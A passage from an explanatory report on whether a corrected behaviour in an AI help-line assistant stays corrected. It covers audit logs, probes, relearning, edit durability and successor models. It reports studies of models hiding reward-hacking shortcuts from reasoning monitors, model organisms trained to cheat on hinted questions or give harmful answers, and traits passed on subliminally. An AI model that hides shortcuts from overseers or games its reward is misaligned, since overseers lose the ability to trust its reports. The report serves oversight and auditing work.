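| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An auditor who counted mentions of shortcuts would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the signs of shortcuts are proportional to their number, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often.

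This was one small training run, not part of any model Google released, and taking a shortcut is different from following a ruling. But the experiment shows that a model can stop mentioning a practice and still continue it. The assistant could do the same with Ruling 12, particularly if the developer's training penalised every reply whose reasoning cited it. It is safer to reward the right answer without scoring the reasoning.

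Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile, because the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts even at the end. If the assistant refuses a carer and cites the old rule, the auditor has a likely cause to test, but the auditor learns very little if the assistant refuses without citing it.

### How quickly the old behaviour returns

Another test is to train the corrected model on the old ruling again and measure how quickly the refusals come back. A model that still contains much of what it learned from the ruling should need less training than one never trained on it. Hsu and colleagues list this relearning time among the measures researchers use to compare unlearned and retrained models.

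In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a tiny model with 810,496 weights to complete a sentence with a secret, such as a five-digit number. They edited different parts of the model to suppress the secret, then trained it on the secret again until it gave the right completion with a probability above 90%.

| Part of the model that they edited | Training steps until the secret returned |
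|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrices (part of the attention mechanism) | 1 |
| Feedforward layers | 3 |
| Both of these | 3 |
| Embeddings (the vectors for single characters) | 2 |

The secret came back in a single step after one kind of edit. Rupa and Andy conclude that such a secret had never left the model. The table alone isn't enough to show this, because it has no row for a model that never knew the secret. A model this small might learn a short number from scratch within three steps. Oddly, the unedited model also took longer than one of the edited ones, which suggests that differences of a step or two mean little here.

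When the researchers trained the edited model on ordinary text that did not contain the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3% for all fifty steps. So the secret returned only when they trained the model on it directly.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ran a better-controlled version on models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model in three stages. First they taught it a behaviour, such as giving safe replies to harmful requests. Then they trained it on the opposite behaviour until its score returned to the starting level, within half a percentage point for safety. Finally they taught it the first behaviour again. Models with more training in the first stage learned faster in the third, although all had the same score when that stage began. The pattern also appeared when the behaviour was writing positive or negative film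 reviews, and when it was giving harmful advice.

The comparison works because the models behaved alike but had different training histories. An auditor of the help line could use the same design. The developer would copy the corrected assistant and a reference model that had never trained on Ruling 12, check that both refuse carers about equally often, and train both copies on the same small set of old refusals. If the corrected assistant starts refusing sooner than the reference, some effect of Ruling 12 has survived in its weights. The developer should delete both copies afterwards, since the test restores the bad ruling.

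If the model relearns the old ruling quickly, a small amount of unlucky training could bring the refusals back, but this doesn't mean that it is refusing any carer now.

### Measurements inside the model

A developer can also look for traces without training anything. The first method is to measure the probabilities that a model assigns to text. Huang and colleagues did this for the examples from their first stage at the end of the second stage, when behaviour had returned to the starting level. The figures below give the typical probability of each word fragment in those examples for one run of the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B.

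| First-stage examples | No first stage | After 128 steps | After 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies | 25.3% | 31.6% | 35.3% |
| Positive film reviews | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Negative film reviews | 4.8% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Harmful advice | 9.8% | 12.5% | 11.9% |

In every case, the old examples remained more probable than in the original model, and two further runs gave the same result. Part of the rise may not come from the first stage, because the second stage used replies to the same kind of request, or other film reviews, and could have made all such text more probable. The increase between 128 and 1,024 steps is harder to explain that way, though it is small for the reviews and irregular for the harmful advice. Huang and colleagues advise against auditing a model by its behaviour alone, and limit their claims to supervised fine-tuning with modest amounts of data.

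The help line's developer could run this check in an afternoon by computing the probability of the old refusals under both the corrected assistant and the copy of the weights from before March, then comparing the two. As with the film reviews, a difference could also come from the developer's fine-tuning since then.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to distinguish two kinds of text using a model's internal activity, the long list of numbers each layer produces as the model reads. Rupa and Andy collected passages that a model had memorised, such as the opening of a well-known software licence, and wrote a paraphrase of each that the model had not memorised. They trained the probe on all the pairs except one and tested it on that one. Since the probe had never seen the test passage, it could succeed only by detecting something that memorised passages have in common.

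They also applied the probe to a version of the tiny model that had memorised nine secrets.

| Model | Probability of giving a secret | Best accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 0.98 | 1.000 |
| After editing with MEMIT | 0.000084 | 1.000 |
| After imitating a model that never knew the secrets | 0.000026 | 0.922 |
| The model it imitated | 0.000007 | 0.661 |

Editing made the secrets practically impossible to obtain, yet the probe still identified every memorised opening. For the third row, Rupa and Andy trained the model to copy the outputs of one that had never memorised anything. Its answers became almost the same as that model's, but its internal activity did not. Elsewhere, in a chain of models that each trained the next, an internal measurement detected a trait that did not show in their answers.

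The probe only separates openings that once led to a secret from openings that never did, so a perfect score here does not show that anybody can read the secret out of the model or that the trace affects the answers. In Pythia-70M, a small model trained on ordinary text, Rupa and Andy removed the direction in the internal activity that the probe relied on, and the model still recited the memorised passages almost as well as before. The part that the probe detects and the part that produces the recitation seem largely separate.

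How much such a trace matters depends on the correction's purpose. A surviving trace is a reason to doubt that the developer has kept a promise to remove a carer's personal details. If the panel only wants carers to get the dose, a trace that never affects an answer is harmless, except that it may make the old ruling easier to relearn.

Probes can also miss information that a model has learned. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a new secret until the model had learned it thoroughly, then applied a probe they had trained on passages from the model's original training data. The probe scored 0.500 in almost every layer, the same as guessing. This is a serious problem for the help line because its assistant learned Ruling 12 through fine-tuning.

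An auditor can also mistake a probe accuracy far below 0.5, the level of chance, for thorough erasure. One of the correction methods that Rupa and Andy tested reduced a probe's accuracy to 0.189, but reversing that probe's answers would make it right 81% of the time. The figure to report is the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy.

Some of a probe's signal comes from sources other than memory. A version of Pythia-70M with random weights, which had learned nothing, produced more than half the average signal of the trained version. Probe scores, like refusal rates, should therefore be compared with a reference model's.

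The control would be harder to design for a ruling than for a memorised passage. A probe could easily learn to tell a carer's request from a patient's, but it would succeed in any competent model because the requests themselves differ. The assistant also needs that distinction to apply Ruling 15. To find a trace of Ruling 12, the probe would have to do better in the corrected assistant than in one never trained on Ruling 12. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

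### What a retrieval log proves

A system with a case base can keep a log of every record the program places in the model's input. Suppose the help line has sent 12,000 replies since 12 October, and the log shows that Record 12 was not in the input for any of them. If the log is complete, the text of Record 12 did not reach the model for any of the 12,000 replies, so the auditor does not need the 3/*n* bound.

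The proof covers only one text and one route into the model's input. A search of the log for Record 12 misses the one-line summary, and a log of retrieved records may leave out old text that can enter through the conversation history or the standing instructions. The help line should therefore store the complete input for each reply, along with the version of the model that answered. Outsiders also need some assurance that nobody has altered the log, such as a copy sent daily to an independent body.

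A tester can't use the log to prove whether the old ruling has an effect in the weights, or the developer's list of training examples, because the list doesn't show which examples affected a particular reply.

A record's presence in the log also doesn't prove that it affected the reply, since the model may have disregarded it. The auditor can test this easily if the complete input for the reply is on file, by running the model with and without the record. Each version of the input needs several runs because the model's answers vary. Suppose a carer was refused help and the input contained the summary. If the assistant refuses in 45 of 50 runs with the summary and in 3 of 50 without it, the summary caused most of the refusals. The test requires the same version of the model, so the help line should investigate complaints before its supplier retires that version.

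If removing each text in turn makes no difference, the auditor can remove all the retrieved records at once, in case two of them repeat the same rule. If the refusals still continue, the cause is in the weights or the rest of the input. To find out which, the auditor can run the same input through a reference model that never trained on Ruling 12. If that model gives the carer the dose, the refusals come from the assistant's weights, though the auditor can't tell from a single reference model whether Ruling 12 or some other difference in training caused them.

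## Whether the correction lasts through new training and new models

A clean audit in November covers only one version of the assistant. In January the developer may train that version further, for instance on vaccination bookings. By the summer the supplier may have withdrawn it and offered a newer model. Ruling 12 can come back after either change, but in different ways.

| Event | Starting weights | How Ruling 12 could return |
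|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the corrected assistant further | The corrected ones | The new training wears the correction down |
| A successor learns from the old assistant's outputs | Those of a base model | The outputs contain the old refusals, or a hidden trace of them |
| A successor trains afresh on the developer's data | Those of a base model | The examples from March are still in the data |

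### Edited facts after further training

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited facts in several models, fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions and counted the edits that still worked. They tried 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning, and in most of them some edits stopped working.

Fine-tuning undid more of AlphaEdit's edits than MEMIT's. With 100 edits to Llama 2 7B, low-rank fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 93% to 58% for AlphaEdit and from 86% to 76% for MEMIT. In GPT-J, after 10,000 edits, 25% of AlphaEdit's successful edits stopped working, compared with 16% of MEMIT's. To limit side effects, AlphaEdit confines each change to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this makes its edits fragile, because further training can overwrite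 those directions without increasing the loss. If so, the method that best protects Ruling 15 may produce a correction to Ruling 12 that doesn't last as long.

Losses also tended to grow with the number of edits. In GPT-J, low-rank fine-tuning took 10 percentage points off MEMIT's success rate with 100 edits and 30 points with 10,000. The help line has only one ruling to change, so the 10-point loss is the better guide. The same type of training can also cause different losses in different models. Updating all the weights hardly affected 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, but in Llama 2 it cut their success rate from 51% to 10%.

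Any further training makes a model forget some of what it knows, so edited facts should be compared with facts the model learned in the ordinary way. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 original ones in GPT-2 XL. They fine-tuned the model on four kinds of task, after removing any text that shared a key word with the facts. The model retained about 80% of the original facts whatever the task, and generally a smaller share of the edited ones. The exception was MALMEN, a method that trains a separate network to compute the weight changes, whose edits lasted about as well as original facts in three of the four tasks.

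A high probability for an edited answer right after the edit was a poor sign that the edit would last. GPT-2 XL gave newly edited answers a probability above 99% and the original facts only about 60%, yet it lost the edited answers sooner.

When an edit failed, the model usually gave a new answer instead of returning to the old one. In one of Wen and Zhang's examples, an edit made the model name Apple instead of Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. After two passes of training on unrelated web text, its most likely answer was Intel. Cheng and colleagues saw the same drift. Editing changed one answer from Paris to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London. If a correction failed at the help line, the model might therefore give a third answer, such as advice to ring the father's doctor. A retest should check whether the carer got the dose, because one that checked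 only for the wording of the old refusal would count that advice as a success.

The two studies disagree about whether leaving the edited layers out of new training protects the edits. When Wen and Zhang trained only the last eight of their model's 48 layers, edited facts lasted as well as original ones. Cheng and colleagues tested 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2. Of these, 96% worked at first and 98% worked after training on all layers, but 72% worked after training that skipped the edited layers. Wen and Zhang had put each fact into a single layer, whereas AlphaEdit spreads its changes over several. Training fewer layers also changes each trained layer more. A developer who wants to use this protection would need to test it on their own model.

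### Suppressed behaviour after further training

Fine-tuning on varied cases is a better way to overrule Ruling 12 than editing, so its durability matters more to the help line. The closest evidence comes from *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The experiments used "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can test remedies.

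One of these models cheated on multiple-choice questions. If the prompt contained a hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had given the answer as E, the model chose E even when E was wrong. Without a hint, it answered normally. For GPT-OSS-20B, a hint turned a correct answer into the planted wrong one 26% of the time before the model was trained to cheat and 70% of the time afterward.

They then tried three methods of removing the habit, using 1,000 new questions that contained misleading hints. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on correct reasoning and answers. The second was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours the better ones. The third was their own method, PEARL. They then trained the repaired models again, either on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems or on new examples of cheating.

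| Method of removal | Cheating after removal | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The middle column is worrying for the help line because training that had nothing to do with hints roughly doubled the rate of cheating. Training on vaccination bookings could likewise bring back some refusals of carers, even if the data contained no refusals. The rates still stayed well below the original model's 26%. The last column is closer to what would happen if somebody reused a large batch of old conversation logs. A smaller batch of 500 examples of cheating raised the rate only to 7.5% after fine-tuning and 5.8% after PEARL.

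Unlearning by gradient ascent did badly. It left GPT-OSS-20B cheating 45% of the time and damaged the smaller Qwen3-4B so much that it answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly.

The second model organism had been trained on insecure code and gave harmful answers 29.5% of the time, across many subjects. Fine-tuning on safe replies reduced this to 3.8%, but training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code raised it to 14.8%. When the model had been corrected with GRPO instead, the same training raised the rate only from 3.2% to 6.3%, and with PEARL the rate stayed below 2%. Training on unrelated reasoning problems did not bring the harmful answers back. Ruling 12 is more like the cheating, because a recognisable kind of request triggers it, and unrelated training did partly restore the cheating.

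PEARL addresses a gap in GRPO. For each reply in a group, GRPO computes

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the reply's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes a reply more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the help line rewards the printed dose with +1 and a refusal with −1, and the assistant writes one dose and three refusals. Then μ is −0.5 and σ is 0.87, so A is 1.73 for the dose and −0.58 for each refusal. If all four replies give the dose, the rewards are equal and the group teaches the assistant nothing. Once the correction has mostly worked, almost every group looks like that. The assistant stops learning, although it may never have practised getting out of a refusal it has already begun.

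PEARL provides that practice by starting some replies partway through an old bad reply. For the help line, a program would cut off a saved refusal at a random point and let the assistant continue. The assistant might start from "I can only discuss medicines with" and earn the reward by ending with the printed dose. The program would score only the words the assistant adds.

The help line would need to repeat the exercise for the father's prescription record, this time rewarding the assistant for completing the refusal. Otherwise the assistant could learn to abandon every refusal it starts, including those under Ruling 15.

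On Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against training on 2,000 examples of cheating, perhaps because its examples targeted the hints directly. A ruling about carers is an equally clear target, so the developer could reasonably start with ordinary fine-tuning and turn to PEARL if refusals return. The PEARL study covered only two habits in two families of models, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a ruling.

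### A successor trained on the old assistant's outputs

Developers often train a new model partly on text that an older one wrote. The help line's logs from March to October contain hundreds of polite refusals to carers, and a successor trained on those logs will learn Ruling 12 from these explicit examples.

Mentions of goblins may have spread this way through OpenAI's models. The company found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and it suspects a loop in which one model's rewarded answers became training material for later ones. It later filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anybody found the cause, so OpenAI had to rely on an instruction in the prompt for its coding tool Codex. The panel could face the same problem if it overrules Ruling 12 in October and the supplier finalized the successor's training data in September.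 It would then have to rely on retrieval of Ruling 31 as a stopgap.

Filtering was awkward even for goblins, because the search also turned up suspicious mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Refusals are harder to filter. A refusal under Ruling 12 may use the same words as one under Ruling 15, so someone has to check what the relative asked for.

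A trait can also pass between models through text that never mentions it, a process researchers call subliminal learning. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed this through ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had each copy continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything but digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining replies, and that copy wrote the numbers for the next one, forming a chain they call a lineage.

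The owl-trained models mentioned owls in every answer to a set of questions about choosing an animal. Their first successors did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, although none of these successors had trained on a word about owls. The original model never mentioned one in 300 answers. After the first step, the rate fell by about a tenth per generation on average:

0.556 × 0.898⁹ ≈ 0.211

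The preference also fell more slowly over time, from about 14% a generation early on to 7% later. Ten generations are too few to show whether it would eventually disappear.

All these answers came with Qwen's standard system prompt, a standing instruction that was also used during training. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth-generation models never mentioned an owl in 180 answers, but a probe still detected the preference on every question. They then calculated the average difference in internal activity between a tenth-generation model and the original one, and added it to the original model's activity while it answered. The original model mentioned owls in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. The same procedure with models from an owl-free lineage produced no mentions of owls. So the tenth generation still had something that could produce the preference, even when its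 own answers didn't show it.

For the help line, this is a reason to test a successor model with the exact standing instructions it will have in service. A developer who tests the model without them may see no refusals, then see refusals once the instructions are added.

The figures come from three lineages of one model with 7 billion weights, all trained with low-rank adapters. The researchers chose two of the three random seeds because those owl-trained models reliably produced usable numbers. In another lineage, the first model answered mostly in words, so the filter left almost nothing to train on and the preference disappeared. A typical lineage might therefore lose the preference much sooner.

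### Is the hidden route a quirk of low-rank training?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect first rose and then fell as the rank, or size, of the adapter increased, and that it disappeared when training updated all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One model trained on a wolf-loving model's numbers mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt from its training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only with low-rank training. On this view, old outputs pose little risk to a supplier that updates all the weights, provided that it removes the visible refusals.

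Two later studies make that view hard to sustain. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out that Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for adapters of every size. When Feng's team tuned the rate for each size separately, the trait transferred most strongly with the smallest adapters. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving model, a model with the smallest possible adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned model. But with 500,000 distinct sequences, the preference also transferred strongly under full fine-tuning. Low-rank training seems to reduce the amount of data needed rather than cause the effect, and large suppliers have plenty of data.

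Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found the effect with full fine-tuning, in a model with 160 million weights. It appeared even between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though it was usually much weaker. When both models were the same, 97% of the trained models showed a stronger preference than every untreated comparison model, and the probability of the preferred animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, and the typical rise was less than one point. Moving to an unrelated base model would therefore remove most of the risk from this route.

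Models can pass on abilities as well as preferences for animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model of 35 billion weights became better at counting letters by training on another model's ordinary answers to instructions. Nobody seems to have tested whether a ruling can be passed on this way. Ruling 12 would probably leave a fainter trace than the preference for owls, because it applies only when a relative asks about a dose, while the owl-trained models named owls at every opportunity. The refusals that anyone can read in the logs are the greater danger, so the developer should remove those first.

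Training on a corrected model's outputs can even strengthen the correction. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) took models that had unlearned a subject, such as Korean or multiplication, and used their outputs to train new models from random weights. The new models kept the unlearning and relearned the subject much more slowly than the first models did. Starting from random weights is too expensive for the help line, but a supplier already building a new model could train it on examples written by the corrected assistant.

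### A successor trained afresh

A supplier may instead start from a new base model and repeat the fine-tuning with the stored training data. The new model has never had the correction, so whether it gives the carer her dose depends entirely on the data. Adding examples of Ruling 31 does not cancel the old examples.

Suppose the data contain *m* old refusals of carers and *n* new examples that give the dose, for requests so similar that the model can't tell the two groups apart. If *p* is the probability that the model gives the dose, the loss on these examples is

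−[*n* log *p* + *m* log(1 − *p*)]

which is smallest when *p* = *n* / (*n* + *m*). With 400 of each, the best-fitting model refuses half the carers. With 1,200 new examples it still refuses a quarter, and getting down to 1% would take 39,600. Deleting the 400 old refusals achieves more than any of this. In practice the order of training matters as well, and a developer who saves the new examples for the end gives them more weight. That helps only until somebody shuffles the data for the next model.

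Deletion works only for examples the developer can find, and it is easy to miss conversations that somebody later added as examples of good service.

The developer has no control over some of the data. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay on how today's model behaviour may shape later models, suggests that a new model can learn from what people write online about older ones. If carers complained on forums that the help line never gives out doses, a later model might learn that it should behave that way too. According to the essay, this should be easy to overcome for a narrow, noticeable behaviour, because the developer can train against it directly, but harder for general attitudes. Ruling 12 is narrow, but "discuss medicines only with the patient" is closer to an attitude, so it may be harder to correct.

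### Why old choices are costly to change

The technical work may be easier than getting a company to rewrite its rules for how its model should behave. Forethought lists several reasons why the company will hesitate. Lawyers, engineers, managers and outside advisers all had to agree on the first version, and the company would have to bring them together again. It has built its training process around that version. It has also watched the existing behaviour through a vast number of conversations and knows where it goes wrong, whereas a new rule could fail in ways nobody has seen. The people who wrote the old text may also be attached to it.

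A correction also disrupts users and other companies. People get used to a model's habits and object when they change, and programmers build software that relies on those habits. For example, a pharmacy chain might have set up its phone system to send every refused carer to a pharmacist, and scheduled staff for those calls. After Ruling 31 the calls stop, and the pharmacist no longer hears from carers who also had other worries.

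Public expectations can also keep a rule in place. Forethought thinks they will mostly protect good rules, since people notice when a company abandons something they value. At the help line, patients who know that their prescription records are confidential would protest if Ruling 15 weakened, but few people would defend Ruling 12.

The essay argues from how organisations usually behave and does not measure these costs. The costs also apply to a case base, where the panel still has to get agreement and someone still has to change the phone system. But changing a record takes minutes and is easy to reverse, so the panel can try Ruling 31 for a month before anyone commits to a round of training. Retraining may have to wait for the next scheduled update, and a ruling everybody agrees is wrong can stay in force until then.

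### What carries over in a case base

Record 12 and its mark are text, so they stay the same when the supplier replaces the model, and Ruling 31 can accompany them without retraining. But the parts of the system that find and read the records do change, and any of them can undo the correction.

A new embedding model gives every text a new vector. The help line has to recompute all of them, because a score between an old vector and a new one means nothing. Old settings may then stop working. In an earlier example, a carer asked for her father's prescription record, Ruling 31 scored 0.36, and a minimum score of 0.5 kept that ruling out of the results. Suppose the new embedding model adds a fourth number for how much a text concerns medicines, and both texts get a 5. The request becomes (0, 3, 4, 5) and Ruling 31 becomes (4, 3, 0, 5), so

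cosine = (0 + 9 + 0 + 25) / (√50 × √50) = 34 / 50 = 0.68

Ruling 31 now passes the minimum and appears beside Ruling 15 when someone asks for a confidential file, although neither record has changed. The program that rebuilds the index can also return Record 12 to the search by mistake if it reads the archive along with the live records.

The OVERRULED mark may affect a new language model more or less than it affected the old one, just as the same end date affected models of different sizes differently. The new model may also have a stronger habit of its own, such as a general caution about medicines, that competes with Ruling 31. Somebody usually rewrites the standing instructions to suit a new model. If they leave out the words "except any marked OVERRULED", the assistant is again instructed to follow every ruling it sees.

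The help line therefore has to rerun its tests after each such change, and it will learn more if it makes the changes one at a time. After replacing the embedding model, it can compare the old and new search results for past requests without generating any answers. After replacing the language model, it can give the new model the same complete inputs it stored from the old one, so that any shift in the refusal rate beyond chance comes from the model. No published test seems to follow one set of marked records through a change of model, so the help line can't look up how often such a change causes trouble.

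### What the developer has to keep

A correction in the weights does not transfer to a new base model. An adapter or a ROME edit fits only the old model's matrices, and the new model has different ones, so the developer has to repeat the correction.

The first is the text of Ruling 31, with its reason and limits. The training examples can't replace it, because a later developer who sees only examples of carers receiving doses has to guess whether teachers should get them too.

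The training data should include both the new answers and the refusals that must stand, each labelled with the ruling it came from. The labels matter most when a later panel overrules Ruling 31, because without them the developer will have to search for traces of that ruling, as it did for Ruling 12. The list of deleted examples should be kept with the training data so that nobody restores them from an old backup.

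The test set has to stay out of training, because a model that has seen the questions can pass by remembering the answers. Each question should come with the leaflet it refers to, since manufacturers revise their leaflets and an old dose may no longer be correct. The previous model's results are worth keeping too, so that if the new model refuses 2% of carers, the developer can tell whether that is better or worse than before.

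Forethought recommends preparing data and tests of this kind before a change becomes urgent, and trying the new behaviour in a smaller internal model first. The help line could do this for any ruling the reviewers already doubt.

Reusing stored training data can also pass on the old assistant's other habits. This could happen if the old assistant wrote the replies in the examples for Ruling 31 and its successor is trained from the same base model. If the developer still has the text of the ruling, it can have the new model write new examples from that text and use the old test set to check the result.
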